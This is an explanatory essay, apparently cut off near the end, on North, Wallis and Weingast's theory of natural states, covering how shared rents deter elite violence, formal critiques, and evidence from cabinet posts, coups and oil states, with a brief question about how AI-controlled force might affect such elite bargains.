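# Natural states and limited access orders: how sharing rents among armed elites keeps the peace, and what AI-controlled force would do to it

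## What is a natural state?

A natural state, or limited access order, is a society whose powerful groups keep the peace among themselves by sharing privileges and excluding everyone else. These privileges may include control of land, trade, tax collection or banking, or the right to found a church. The economic historian and Nobel laureate Douglass North, the economist John Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast developed the idea in the 2000s. In their view, it describes almost every large society of the past ten thousand years, and it still described most countries when they wrote.

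The theory starts from the fact that for most of history, and in much of the world today, several groups in a society could each do a great deal of damage if they chose to. These groups might be lords with armed retainers, provincial commanders, party militias or a palace guard. The government in such a society has no secure monopoly of violence, and may be little more than an understanding among these groups. People in rich democracies, by contrast, tend to assume that the government has the soldiers and the police, and that nobody else could seriously challenge them.

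*Limited Access Orders* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2012) describes the potential for violence in many societies as latent, because organisations refrain from violence in most years but occasionally find it useful. The threat can shape everyone's behaviour even when nobody gets hurt, so a count of the dead is a poor guide to how much violence matters in a place. *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2006) gives the example of Bangladesh before an election, where political competition was fierce but very unlike the kind in civics textbooks. *The Economist* had reported that one party admitted handing out staves to its followers, and that politicians were buying bullet-proof vests.

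### Rents, elites and organisations

In economics, a rent is income from an asset or privilege above what its holder could earn in the next best use. *Violence and Social Orders* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2009) gives the example of a worker who would do a job for $10 an hour but not for $9.99. If the job pays $15, then $5 of that is rent. The holder of a country's only licence to import cement collects a much bigger rent, because the licence keeps competitors away. If fighting would destroy a rent, its holder has a reason not to fight.

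A violence specialist is a person or group able to organise armed force, such as a warlord, a general or the head of a criminal gang. Their violence potential is how much damage they could do, or how likely they would be to win, in a fight. The dominant coalition consists of the powerful groups that together run a society and share its privileges. Its members are the elites, and they can include people who command no force themselves, such as an archbishop or a cement importer. According to the theory, practically every member of the elite in a natural state has an ally with soldiers. The elite bargain is the arrangement by which elites share rents and leave one another alone.

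The theory relies heavily on the concept of an organisation, which North and his co-authors distinguish from an institution. Institutions are rules, such as speed limits, and include unwritten rules and shared expectations about how others will behave. Organisations are groups of people who coordinate what they do, such as a firm, a church or the highway police.

An adherent organisation holds together only as long as every member finds it worthwhile to stay. For example, if a few neighbours share lifts to work, one of them will drive alone when sharing stops suiting that person. A contractual organisation, such as a business partnership, needs an outsider to enforce its members' agreements. It can do more than an adherent organisation because the partners can take each other to court, so each can make promises today that might be inconvenient to keep next year.

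The outsider that enforces an organisation's agreements is usually the state. But nobody stands above the state to enforce its own leaders' promises to each other, so the dominant coalition has to be an adherent organisation, held together only by its members' interests. The coalition can still enforce agreements for other organisations. If it lets only its members form companies backed by the courts, it gives them one of the most valuable privileges there is. "Limited access" mainly refers to this restriction.

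### Three social orders

According to North and his co-authors, humans have lived under only three kinds of social order. The oldest is the foraging order, in which hunter-gatherers live in bands of perhaps 25 to 50 people who all know each other. They keep order through these personal ties, which stops working as numbers grow. Permanent groups of more than several hundred people did not appear until about ten thousand years ago. In 2006 North and his co-authors described most foraging societies as extremely violent, but in their later book they admit that the evidence is contested.

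The limited access order, or natural state, arose with farming and the first cities, between five and ten thousand years ago. Examples run from Mesopotamia in the third millennium BCE through Rome and Tudor England to the Soviet Union and present-day Nigeria. The term refers to a way of using the economy, in which the people in charge restrict who may do valuable things and the resulting rents give the powerful a stake in the existing order. It does not refer to a form of government, and kings, juntas, ruling parties and elected presidents have all presided over natural states.

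The term "natural state" is a deliberate reference to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", a condition with no government and hardly any cooperation. A natural state does have a government, often an elaborate one. It is called natural because societies of any size seem to arrive at it by default.

Life in such a society depends on who people are and whom they know. People outside the elite attach themselves to a patron, who protects them in return for labour, votes or a share of the crop, and who answers in turn to someone higher up. North and colleagues argue that these personal ties, which look like corruption from outside, also help to contain violence, so a reformer who cuts them may set off fighting. A natural state can seldom apply an impersonal rule, one that treats everyone in a category alike. North and colleagues remark that natural states cannot even issue driving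 licences impersonally, citing a 2007 study of corruption in India by Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues.

In an open access order, all citizens may form economic and political organisations, the law treats them alike, and the army and police answer to a political system that citizens can compete to control. People still seek rents, but newcomers keep competing them away, and the theory holds that this competition also keeps the order open. Not everyone has to be a citizen. *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2007) suggests that a society where 5 percent of people have full rights is probably a limited access order, while one where a third or more have them can probably sustain open access. The 2006 paper places the rise of open access within the last 300 years, while the book places it at the start of the nineteenth century, led by Britain, France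 and the United States after each had met three "doorstep conditions" concerning law, organisations and the military. The book estimated in 2009 that perhaps 25 countries, with 15 percent of the world's people, had open access, and that the other 175 or so were natural states.

The theory holds that natural states and open access orders are two distinct kinds of society, rather than two ends of one scale. Its proponents support this with growth figures from 1950 to 2004, comparing countries with incomes above $20,000 a head in 2000, excluding four oil states, with all those below. In the years when they grew, the poorer countries grew faster, by 5.35 percent on average against 3.88 percent for the rich ones. But their incomes shrank in about a third of all years, by 4.88 percent on average, while the rich countries' incomes shrank in only 16 percent of years, by 2.33 percent on average. Overall,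 the rich group grew by roughly 2.9 percent a year and the rest by 1.9 percent. On this evidence, rich countries got rich mainly because their incomes shrank less often, as one would expect if their social order copes better with shocks.

The comparison has a weakness because it sorts countries by their income near the end of the period, so a country whose economy rarely shrank was more likely to land in the rich group for that reason alone. The book's count of trade and business organisations is also ambiguous evidence for two distinct orders. The poorest countries had 2.8 per million people and the richest about 64, but the number rises at every step in between. Although the largest absolute increase comes at the last step, this pattern is compatible with countries varying along a single scale.

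### Fragile, basic and mature

Natural states vary enormously; in the 2000s, their average incomes differed by a factor of 20. In the 2007 paper for the World Bank, North and colleagues divide them into three types according to who has access to violence and what sorts of organisation can survive.

A fragile limited access order can barely hold together. The examples given in 2007 were Afghanistan, Haiti, Iraq and Somalia. Each faction in the coalition has its own fighters, and its share of the rents follows its military strength. If its share falls behind its strength, it demands more or fights for it. Everybody might gain from firmer rules, but nobody can believe promises made by a coalition that may change within six months. Laws stay simple, as in the book's example, the code of the Salian Franks in early medieval Europe, which is largely a list of fines. The fine was 15 solidi (gold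 coins) for stealing a castrated pig or cutting off a man's middle finger, and 600 for killing a count. A fixed payment gave the injured family an alternative to revenge, and the amount depended on who the victim was.

In a basic limited access order, the state is durable but few other organisations are. The paper's examples are Cuba, North Korea and Burma. Anyone who wants to run a complex organisation has to do so through the state or the ruling party, because the coalition sees any independent organisation as a threat. The state develops settled ways of handling dangerous moments, such as a succession or the division of spoils. But in most basic orders the capacity for violence remains dispersed, and members of the elite keep their ties to people who can protect them.

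A mature limited access order has private firms and other elite organisations that are separate from the state but still need its permission to operate. India, South Africa and most of Latin America are examples in the paper's classification. These organisations are strong enough to punish a government that breaks its promises, which makes those promises more credible. Armed force belongs to distinct organisations within the state, whereas in a fragile order every political and economic network has its own armed men.

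Nothing makes a society advance through these stages, and many have regressed. The authors consider Germany in 1913 a mature order close to open access, but under the Nazis it became more like a basic one. Rwanda and Yugoslavia regressed when they fell into violence. In 2007 the authors thought that Bolivia, Venezuela and Russia were regressing too, as their governments nationalised, controlled or outlawed organisations that had been independent. Rome regressed over centuries. The early Republic solved its succession problem with two consuls who stepped down after a year, which worked as long as the Senate could discipline a consul who refused. That arrangement broke down when Sulla marched an army into the city in 88 BCE, and Julius Caesar did the same in 49 BCE.

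North, Wallis and colleagues acknowledge that the types shade into one another. They say the Roman Empire, for example, moved back and forth between basic and mature for four hundred years. Placing a country is therefore partly a matter of judgement. Their later research in *In the Shadow of Violence* complicates the classification further. Drawing on nine case studies, including Mexico, the Philippines and South Korea, they found that control of violence, the credibility of law and the durability of organisations typically changed at different speeds, and sometimes in different directions, so a country can have respectable courts and an unreliable army.

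### How the theory developed

The 2006 paper, issued by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, was the first statement of the theory. The World Bank paper followed a year later, with Steven Webb of the Bank as a fourth author, and criticized development policy. It argued that donors keep introducing competition, markets and elections into societies where limits on competition keep the peace. It also separated two tasks that donors tend to treat as one: raising incomes from about $400 per person to $8,000, which happens within the limited access order, and raising them from there to $35,000, which requires leaving it.

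*Violence and Social Orders* (2009) applies the argument to a wide range of history. It describes itself as a conceptual framework rather than a formal model that would yield tests, and it uses historical cases as illustrations. It concedes that specialists will object that some examples are taken out of context. The country studies, published around the turn of 2013, tried to apply the framework in more concrete detail.

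In *Access orders and the 'new' new institutional economics of development*, Gray (2016) treats the access orders framework as the latest reformulation of new institutional economics, the school that explains economic performance by the rules people live under. Gray also notes that North and his associates claim a radical break with earlier models. The break is clearest in how they treat the state.

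Economists had mostly treated the state as a single actor. The best-known version is the "stationary bandit" of Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), an idea he got from reading about the warlords of 1920s China. Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, yet most people there seem to have preferred him to roving bandits like White Wolf, whose army he defeated. Olson's explanation is that a roving bandit takes everything, so people have little reason to produce much. A bandit who settles down and monopolises theft does better by taking a regular share, because his victims then have a reason to work and save. He will even pay for public goods. If he collects a third of any rise in national income, he should keep spending on them until his last dollar raises that income by three dollars, which earns him one dollar back.

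It is an elegant argument, and it explains a good deal about why a selfish ruler might provide order. North and colleagues object that it begins too late. Olson's bandit already has his monopoly of force, and how anyone comes to have one is the thing that needs explaining. Feng had an army, and an army has officers; in a model with one decision-maker, the question of why they obey never comes up. For North and his co-authors a king is only as strong as the coalition behind him, and no king can beat all of his peers at once. (The criticism falls on North as well, whose own theory of 1981 had a single revenue-maximising monarch.)

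Olson's picture could still be right if a violence specialist could be sure that no rival would ever emerge. According to a footnote in the 2006 paper, such a specialist would do better to crush the other specialists, impose peace and keep the gains, but another one always arises.

In the natural states that scholars have studied, anyone who wanted force had to get it from other people, any of whom might become a rival. If AI systems and machines did the surveillance, policing and fighting instead, with few or no soldiers, would the bargains among elites end, or could they become permanent?

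## Why does sharing rents keep armed elites from fighting?

Two armed rivals can go on fighting even when both would rather stop. In 2006 North and colleagues explained why by imagining a land of small groups with no organised state or army, where two violence specialists live close together. Each protects a few clients and has more to fear from the other than from anyone else. If either disarms first, the other can kill him, so neither disarms and the fighting continues.

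The two men need a credible commitment, which is a promise that others can believe because somebody enforces it or because keeping it is in the promiser's interest. No court can enforce a promise between these two, so each can believe the other only if keeping the promise is in the other's interest.

They can avoid fighting if each accepts the other's right to the land, labour and resources he already controls. People produce more when nobody is fighting over them, so both territories yield more. The extra income is a rent, and it exists only in peace. In their later book, North and colleagues define it as the difference between what a specialist's assets earn when he does not fight and what they earn when he does. If the difference is large enough, each man can see that the other would lose by attacking. One of them might still profit from a surprise attack today, but they will be neighbours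 for years, and North and colleagues rely on these repeated dealings to make restraint the better choice in the long run.

Neither man disarms, because each needs his weapons to deter the other and to intimidate the clients whose work produces the income. They do not have to be equally strong for peace to hold, because even a winner who takes everything is often worse off than if he had not fought. This explanation rests on reasoning about incentives, and North and colleagues say they lack the evidence to trace how the first natural states arose.

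### A worked example

Suppose that A and B together collect 100 a year in peace, while war would leave only 60 a year, all of it for the winner. A would win with probability p, so fighting would give him 60p a year on average, and he will accept any peace that gives him at least that much. B would win with probability 1 − p, so he will accept any peace that gives him at least 60(1 − p). These two minimums add up to 60 whatever p is, so the 100 collected in peace is enough to cover both, with 40 left over.

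If they are evenly matched (p = 0.5), each man would accept 30, and an equal split gives each 50. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, he wants at least 54 and would rather fight than take 50. B expects only 6 from a war, so he should be willing to give way, and any new split that gives A between 54 and 94 keeps the peace. The equal split would have survived a smaller change, because A prefers it to fighting until his chance of winning passes five in six.

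Now suppose that A and B let anyone enter the trades they have been protecting. Competitors drive down prices, and peace is now worth only 50 a year to A and B together. Their minimum claims still add up to 60. No division of 50 can satisfy both, so at least one does better by fighting. Open entry may be good for everyone who buys salt or cloth, but it removes the elites' reason to leave each other alone, which is why, according to the theory, access must be limited.

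The result assumes that entry lowers the value of peace more than the value of victory. That makes sense if the winner of a war can throw the newcomers out and restore the old monopolies. If he could not, and victory were worth only 40 a year, the two claims would add up to 40, and a peace worth 50 would hold even with open markets. So the case for limiting access is strongest where the winner can close the market again.

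### Traders, priests and other elites

Once A and B are at peace, they gain from anything that makes their land and people more productive. North and colleagues suggest that each leader might grant one trader the exclusive right to trade across the border between their groups. The trader would lose this privilege if his patron fell, so he would have a strong interest in keeping his patron in power. The leaders can grant similar privileges to clergy, educators and others, until a set of elites controls every valuable activity.

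The armed men also need these people to collect any income. According to North and colleagues, priests and politicians in the earliest recorded societies ran the networks that gathered and redistributed what people produced. One man could fill several roles. The kings of the ancient Chinese states were military leader, political leader and chief shaman.

Economic privileges have to match political power and armed strength, a condition that North and colleagues call the "double balance". A lord who could raise the largest army but held the poorest land would have an obvious reason to fight.

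The arrangement leaves everyone else worse off. Elites encourage specialisation because it raises the income they can tap, but they hold back from the kinds that require more open entry, which erodes rents. North and colleagues add that the holder of a privilege often does not charge the monopoly price. He may sell cheaply to political allies, as when a government supplies water below cost in return for votes. They argue that a society in which all elites charged the monopoly price would be much more productive, because prices would then at least reflect scarcity.

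### How large should the coalition be?

A larger coalition is harder to overthrow, but it has to share the rents among more people. In a footnote to the 2006 paper, North and colleagues treat this as a trade-off, building on Greif, Milgrom and Weingast's earlier model of merchant guilds. As another invented example, suppose the coalition has 100 a year to share equally for as long as it survives.

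| Members | Chance of survival | Expected rent per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 21.3 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 18 |

Three members is best. A fourth would make the coalition safer, but not by enough to make up for his share.

A coalition's size also affects whether its members can trust each other. Elites protect their privileges by threatening to withdraw their support. In a coalition of three, that threat is serious because losing one member cuts the chance of survival from 0.7 to 0.4 and each remaining member's expected share from 23.3 to 20. The other two so have good reason to keep their promises to him. In a coalition of five, losing one member lowers the chance of survival by only 0.05 and raises each remaining member's expected share from 18 to 21.3, so the other four would gain by cheating him. Members of an oversized coalition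 therefore expect smaller shares and cannot be sure of keeping them.

Existing members lose less by admitting a newcomer who brings income with him. A fourth member who added 10 a year to the common pot would roughly make up for their loss.

In the footnote, North and colleagues assume that each extra member adds less to the coalition's safety than the one before. In the table, however, the second and third members each add 0.3, more than the 0.1 that a lone ruler starts with. If the added safety shrank from the first member on, the expected rent per member would be highest for a coalition of one. The argument for sharing power therefore needs the further premise that a ruler on his own is very weak.

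### Shocks and renegotiation

North and colleagues describe social orders as "stable, but not static". The coalition's members and their shares keep changing, but it still creates rents by limiting access. Palace coups, for example, often replace the leaders without changing the social order.

Anything that changes who would win a fight can force a renegotiation. The 2007 paper by North and colleagues lists demography, weather, economic cycles, new technology and threats from outside, and their book adds bumper crops, changes in relative prices and the leaders' own mistakes. If a new weapon that only A can afford raises his chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.9, the equal split no longer holds, even if nothing else has changed and neither man bears the other ill will.

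Peace is still possible in that case, because 100 a year covers both claims. According to the book, groups fight anyway because they misjudge one another's strength. If A and B each believe they have a 90 percent chance of winning, each demands at least 54, and the total of 108 is more than the 100 available in peace. Larger rents leave more room for error. With 100 to share, both men can put their own chances at 80 percent and still reach a deal, since each then demands 48, but with only 70 to share, they cannot reach one even if each puts his chances at 60 percent.

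Privileges can also be hard to adjust in small steps, because they often come with a person's rank. The coalition cannot easily cut a duke's privileges by 8 percent, for example. And if power is shifting fast, the side gaining power may be unable to promise credibly that it will not ask for more next year.

When negotiations fail, the result may be a civil war. The book's examples are Biafra's war with the rest of Nigeria and Bangladesh's with the rest of Pakistan. The result may also be a coup to stop an elected government's policies, as in Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973. Another limited access order usually follows. North and colleagues explain that even people outside the elite tend to prefer a regime that keeps order.

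Researchers who look only at whether elites fought can make this account fit almost any outcome. They can attribute peace to rent shares that matched each elite's strength, and war to a mismatch or a miscalculation. To test the theory, they have to measure rents and strength separately from the fighting.

### The assumption that a new rival always appears

In the worked example, the winner of a war gets 60 a year. But once he has beaten his only rival, he could impose peace and keep everything, so why does his income not recover to 100?

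North and colleagues rely here on a claim in their footnote that another violence specialist always arises. The winner of one contest therefore faces others and never enjoys the full value of peace.

Without that assumption, the bargain is much weaker. Suppose the winner can expect the full 100 a year permanently. If A and B are evenly matched, each expects 50 a year from a war, so their combined claims equal the full 100 available in peace. Only the cost of fighting then deters them, and it may be small compared with decades of undivided income. If A's chance of winning is 0.9, he will not settle for less than about 90.

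Much of the theory therefore depends on a claim that North and colleagues make in a footnote without arguing for it. In the same footnote, they say that the partners to the agreement should together be strong enough to stop new specialists from arising. The two statements are compatible if a coalition can deter newcomers and a lone victor cannot, but North and colleagues do not explain why that should be so.

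The assumption looks safe for most of history, because a victor had to rely on other people for his force. But that dependence comes from how people have organised force so far, not from the logic of rents.

### Violence specialists who stay outside

North and colleagues assume that a violence specialist prefers to belong to the coalition. Van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw (2016), in *Understanding the economics of limited access orders*, doubt this. A specialist can also live by plunder outside the coalition, free of its rules, and they call anyone who does so a warlord. Their medieval examples include robber barons and the captains of roving mercenaries. They set out their full formal model of this choice in van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel (2016), *The economics of violence in natural states*.

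In the model, a fixed number of violence specialists each decide whether to join the elite or become a warlord. Elite members respect one another's privileges and agree on a tax rate. A warlord cannot count on holding his territory for long, so he takes everything it produces. Producers cannot fight back, but they work less when they expect to lose more. Specialists switch between the two occupations until both are equally profitable.

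The share of production that the elite controls, ρ, depends on the number of elite members, e, and the number of warlords, w:

ρ = θeᵐ / (θeᵐ + wᵐ)

Here θ is the advantage that the elite gets from cooperating, and is at least 1. The exponent m lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a group's size matters in a conflict. The model also needs α, which measures how strongly output responds to work. If α is 0.6, then 1 percent more effort yields about 0.6 percent more output. The more output responds, the more a high tax costs the elite, and the most profitable tax rate turns out to be 1 − α. The ratio of elite members to warlords then settles at:

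e/w = ((1 − α)θ)^(1/(1 − m))

Van Bavel and colleagues use values of 0.6 for α, 2 for θ and 0.5 for m in their illustrations. With these values and 100 specialists, the elite taxes at 40 percent, 39 specialists join it, and 61 become warlords. Because the 39 cooperate better, they control about 62 percent of production. Together, the elite and the warlords take 63 percent of total production.

If α rises to 0.8, the elite halves its tax rate to 20 percent. The lower tax makes membership of the elite less attractive compared with plunder, so the elite shrinks to 14 members and the number of warlords grows to 86. Together they take 64 percent from producers, about the same share as before, but most of it now goes to warlords.

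Van Besouw and colleagues conclude that warlords are always present in natural states, not only when a coalition breaks down. They cite Liberia in the 1980s, where officers left the government army with their soldiers and turned to predation. In the model, producers benefit most from an elite that cooperates well. With θ at 4 and α back at 0.6, the total taken falls to 48 percent.

Whether elites gain by keeping others out depends on m, which measures how much numbers matter in a fight. In one illustration, existing members would prefer a smaller coalition when m is 0.3, would prefer a larger one when it is 0.7, and hardly care when it is 0.5. When numbers matter a great deal, members are worse off leaving men with armies outside. But they cannot simply recruit these men, because a warlord will not join while he earns more on his own. Fewer specialists also join when they expect to have to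 fight over the tax income inside the coalition.

The original theory leaves out the warlord option, which is a real gap. The claim that warlords never disappear is weaker, because it depends partly on the choice to keep m below 1. When m is below 1, a very small group of warlords always controls a disproportionate share of production, so somebody always gains by leaving the elite. Van Besouw and colleagues note that if m is above 1 and θ is large enough, every specialist ends up in the elite.

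All specialists in the model are also identical, so A cannot grow stronger than B. The model does not separately count the destruction caused by open warfare, and its designers say that adding this would only lower production. But in the original theory, elites keep the peace mainly because war is destructive, so we can learn little from the model about whether shared rents can prevent a war between unequal rivals.

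The model's lessons also depend on what one chooses to emphasise. In the June 2016 working paper, the three researchers stressed that small changes in the model's parameters produce very different natural states. In the published version, which uses almost the same equations, they stressed how rigid natural states are.

### Guilds and towns

Van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw have a second disagreement with North and colleagues, based more on history than on algebra. In 2006 North and colleagues argued that people outside the elite cannot make a natural state keep its promises to them, because the state does not need their support to survive. In the theory, elites usually set up the important organisations, and the state enforces their agreements.

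Van Bavel and colleagues point out that merchants, craftsmen and peasants in western Europe founded thousands of guilds, town communities and village communities from the eleventh century onwards. Many of these organizations ran their own courts and settled disputes between members without the state. They also outlasted their members. From the thirteenth century, towns in the Low Countries and Italy sold perpetual annuities, which are promises to pay a yearly sum for ever, and nobody would have bought one from an organization that might dissolve when its founders died.

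These organisations protected their members' income against violence specialists by bargaining over taxes, by using strikes, boycotts and embargoes, and sometimes by fighting. In 1302, at the Battle of the Golden Spurs, militias from the guilds, towns and villages of Flanders defeated a French royal army that included 2,500 trained knights. People outside the elite could evidently pose a credible threat if they organised and armed themselves.

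In the model, one reason the elite might tolerate organisations that help producers shield part of their output is that producers then work harder. The violence specialists can therefore earn more from the output they can still reach, so their income rises with the strength of these organisations up to a point, then falls.

On this evidence, van Bavel and colleagues date the start of the move towards more open societies to the eleventh century, whereas North and colleagues look mainly to England and France between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. Van Bavel and colleagues add that medieval economic growth was strongest first in Italy and then in the Low Countries, where towns and guilds were most independent. This suggests that independent towns and guilds may have helped growth, but rich trading regions may also have found it easier to support strong guilds, and the comparison cannot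 distinguish between the two explanations.

From the fifteenth century, power shifted back to the princes, who could pay for ever larger armies. New military technology also gave them an advantage over the towns. In northern Italy, the French and Spanish kings defeated the town communities and imposed royal rule. In many other places, the leaders of towns and guilds joined the elite. Some towns, such as Florence, began to use force to extract income from the surrounding countryside.

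## Is there evidence that shared rents buy peace?

Researchers have found decent evidence that rulers share rents with people who could hurt them, but much weaker evidence that doing so prevents wars. The theory is hard to test directly because elites seldom disclose what their privileges earn them, and even they can only guess at what they would gain by fighting. Researchers have therefore studied things they can count, such as coups, cabinet posts and barrels of oil.

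### The violence trap

Cox, North and Weingast (2019), in *The Violence Trap*, argue that violence keeps poor countries poor and that poverty in turn keeps them violent. Their data cover 697 regimes in 162 countries since 1840. Hall (2025), in *History in the Shadow of Violence*, a set of lecture slides, gives the following figures for how many years the regimes lasted:

| Percentile of regimes by duration | All countries | Poorer half of countries | 75th to 90th percentile of income | Richest tenth |
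|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 25th | 3 | 2 | 4 | 34 |
| Median | 8 | 7 | 12.5 | 60 |
| 75th | 24 | 17 | 45.5 | 88 |
| 90th | 50 | 34 | 71 | 131 |

In the poorer half of countries, a quarter of regimes ended within two years. Cox and colleagues write in their abstract that the median regime in the developing world has a violent change of leadership once every eight years, but in the table, eight years is the median for all countries and seven is the median for the poorer half. Weingast (2017), in *Adam Smith's Theory of Violence and the Political Economics of Development*, also gives seven for the poorer half.

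The jump from 12.5 years to 60 at the top of the income scale fits the claim that open access orders are a separate kind of society. But we can't tell from the table whether durable regimes make countries rich or rich countries find it easier to keep their regimes. The table also has no data on rents. If anything, it counts slightly against the theory, because an arrangement meant to keep the peace seems to fail about once a decade.

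Cox and colleagues offer an explanation for these failures, using a model that resembles the worked example but counts the cost of war separately. A group with a chance p of winning expects pπ − c from fighting, where π is the total rent the winner would control and c is what the war would cost the group. The more a war would cost its members, the less a coalition has to pay them to avoid one. Suppose two groups are evenly matched and 100 is at stake. Each needs at least 40 to stay peaceful if war would cost it 10, but at least 20 if war would cost it 30.

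War does more economic damage in a complex economy, where firms in one region depend on suppliers and customers in another. Its profits are also harder for a victor to confiscate, which lowers π. But a natural state creates rents by keeping people out of business, which holds back the growth of a complex economy. The risk of war also holds it back, because investors don't want to build a factory that depends on two provinces whose governors may fight each other. So war still does relatively little economic damage, and bargains often break down when a shock changes who is strong. Whoever restores order still has a simple economy, and the best way to pacify the survivors is to hand out monopolies again.

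Weingast finds the same trap in Adam Smith's account of feudal Europe. A lord's land supported the armed men who defended it, so dividing the estate among his sons would have left each too weak to hold his part. Lords therefore left everything to the eldest, which helped defence but kept land from people who might have farmed it better. Weingast takes Smith's history as given, so the example illustrates how the trap works but adds little evidence that it exists.

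For a statistical test, Cox and colleagues used the Hidalgo-Hausmann index of economic complexity, which is high for countries that export many different products that few other countries can make. According to CSGS, a research centre at King's College London that invited Weingast to present the work, they found that complexity strongly deters coups, even after controlling for income per head and the level of democracy.

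This supports the claim that people fight less when they would lose more by fighting. It doesn't test whether sharing rents keeps the peace, because the index measures exports, not privileges. The theory implies that creating rents makes an economy less complex, so a coalition that keeps the peace this way makes peace harder to keep later. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Manufacturers of aircraft parts presumably avoid countries with frequent coups, so complexity and coups would be negatively correlated even if complexity did not deter coups.

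### Who gets the cabinet posts?

The theory also predicts that elites receive rents roughly in proportion to the damage they could do. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2012) came close to testing this in *How Is Power Shared In Africa?* They identified the ethnic group of more than 90 percent of cabinet ministers in 15 African countries from independence to 2004. Ministers control jobs and contracts, so a post is a reasonable proxy for a share of the rents. Population is a rougher proxy for strength, assuming that the leaders of a large group can bring more people into a revolt.

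Francois and colleagues found large coalitions in these countries, where many observers had assumed that a single ethnic group usually monopolised power. Outside Liberia, the groups with at least one minister made up 79 percent of the population on average, whereas in parliamentary democracies only about half of voters typically have their party in the cabinet. For each extra percentage point of the population, a group tended to have about 0.77 of a percentage point more of the cabinet posts. The leader's group also got a modest bonus of fewer than two extra posts in an average cabinet of 25, not counting the leader's own.

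The other groups also received important ministries, not just minor ones such as sport. When Francois and colleagues looked only at the top posts, such as defence, finance and justice, the other groups' shares still followed their size closely, although the leader's bonus was larger.

To explain the pattern, they built a model in which a leader faces two threats. Groups left out of government may revolt, and they are more likely to win if they are numerous, so the leader brings in enough groups to make a revolt unattractive. The groups inside may stage a coup, so the leader gives each of them just enough to make loyalty the better choice. They then used mainly lists of ministers to infer how serious the threats must have been for leaders to share as much as they did. In the ten countries where the model gave usable estimates, the estimated average chance that a coup would succeed was about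 35 percent, close to the actual success rate of 32 percent in the sample.

They also used the model to simulate how leaders would behave if the threats were weaker. When they made revolts more destructive, so that a tenth less was left afterward, the share of the population with a minister fell from 76 percent to 48 percent, and the share of posts held by the leader's group rose from 24 percent to 56 percent. When they instead made coups a quarter less likely to succeed, nobody left the coalition, but the leader's group took 34 percent of the posts. These simulations depend on the model being right. If it is, leaders share power because they are afraid, and they would share much less if they felt safer.

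Liberia is the country that fits worst. Until a coup in 1980, the Americo-Liberians, descended from freed American slaves, held around half of the cabinet seats with about 4 percent of the population. Francois and colleagues point to the group's large military and economic advantage and its support from abroad. The general theory can easily explain this, because a small group with good weapons and foreign support may have more violence potential than a large group without them. But the case shows that population is sometimes a bad measure of strength.

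The study gives strong evidence about how leaders distribute posts. It can't show that the posts kept the peace, because its model assumes that leaders always give away enough to prevent both coups and revolts. Real leaders often misjudged how much was enough, and Liberia, Sierra Leone and Uganda, all in the sample, had civil wars. Francois and colleagues also stress that the benefits of a minister's post may reach only the elite of each group, rather than the people the minister is supposed to represent.

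### Oil and corruption

Several studies found that oil-producing countries have more civil wars, and many researchers blamed bad government, including corruption. Fjelde (2009), in *Buying Peace?*, suspected that corruption in oil states might also help prevent war. Oil can give a ruler plenty of money without taxing citizens, and the ruler can use it to offer jobs, contracts and bribes to anyone who might otherwise organise a rebellion. Such payments suit countries with weak institutions, because a bribe today is more believable than a promise of better schools in five years.

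Fjelde examined 123 countries from 1985 to 1999. They had 67 outbreaks of armed conflict, defined as at least 25 battle deaths in a year, and 22 civil wars, defined as at least 1,000 deaths. She measured corruption by experts' ratings from 0 to 6, which mostly concern patronage, nepotism and overly close ties between politics and business.

Taken by itself, corruption looked harmful. Going from the 5th to the 95th percentile of corruption raised the estimated chance of a new conflict from 1.2 percent a year to 4 percent. Fjelde then let the effect of oil depend on the level of corruption. In the data on smaller conflicts, each additional barrel of oil per person per day changed the log-odds of conflict by

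7.59 − 1.72 × corruption

More oil went with more conflict where corruption was low, but this effect shrank as corruption rose and reached zero at a corruption rating of about 4.4. Above that, more oil went with less conflict, although the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the larger civil wars, the effect of oil reached zero only at a rating of about 5.6, close to the top of the scale. Fjelde concludes that corruption weakens the link between oil and major civil war but doesn't buy peace in oil states.

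In the same estimates, corruption raised the risk of the smaller conflicts unless a country produced more than about 0.15 barrels of oil per person per day. Saudi Arabia was well above that level in the 1990s, while Nigeria, with its much larger population, produced only about a tenth of that amount per person. This fits Basedau and Lay's argument that oil wealth per person determines whether a regime can afford to buy off its opponents. Haiti, Liberia and Sierra Leone had plenty of corruption and no oil, and all three had conflicts in the period Fjelde studied.

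Fjelde gives Gabon as an example of a country with enough money to hand out. President Bongo kept a careful balance of ethnic groups in his patronage network and brought powerful opponents into it, and the country stayed stable, though most people remained poor. In Côte d'Ivoire, cocoa prices fell in the 1980s, and in Zaire, the ruler Mobutu lost his foreign backers in the 1990s. Fjelde argues that corruption became destabilising in both countries once there was less to hand out.

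Another possible explanation is that oil money pays for soldiers as well as allies. Fjelde tried to rule this out by controlling for killings, torture and political imprisonment by the state, and the combination of oil and corruption still showed the pattern she expected. This helps, but a large army can deter rebels without this kind of repression. In the formal model in *A Blessing and a Curse* (Paine 2014), oil discourages wars for control of the central government because the government can spend the proceeds on weapons. The two explanations are hard to separate with national data, since the same ruler often pays for both soldiers and allies.

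Some rents make conflict more likely. Onshore oil raises the risk of civil war, while offshore oil tends to calm conflicts. A plausible reason is that rebels can capture a well on land more easily than a platform at sea. North and colleagues' theory concerns rents that fighting would destroy, so this evidence doesn't contradict it, but anyone testing the theory has to decide in advance which rents would survive a war.

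### The danger of armed partners

Bringing a rival into government gives him a reason to stay loyal, but it also makes it easier for him to seize power. Roessler (2011) argues in *The Enemy Within* that this danger explains why African rulers so often throw out the allies who helped them take power. Those allies have their own soldiers or friends in the army, and neither side can be sure that the other won't strike first. So the ruler eventually removes them from government, often along with the rest of their ethnic group.

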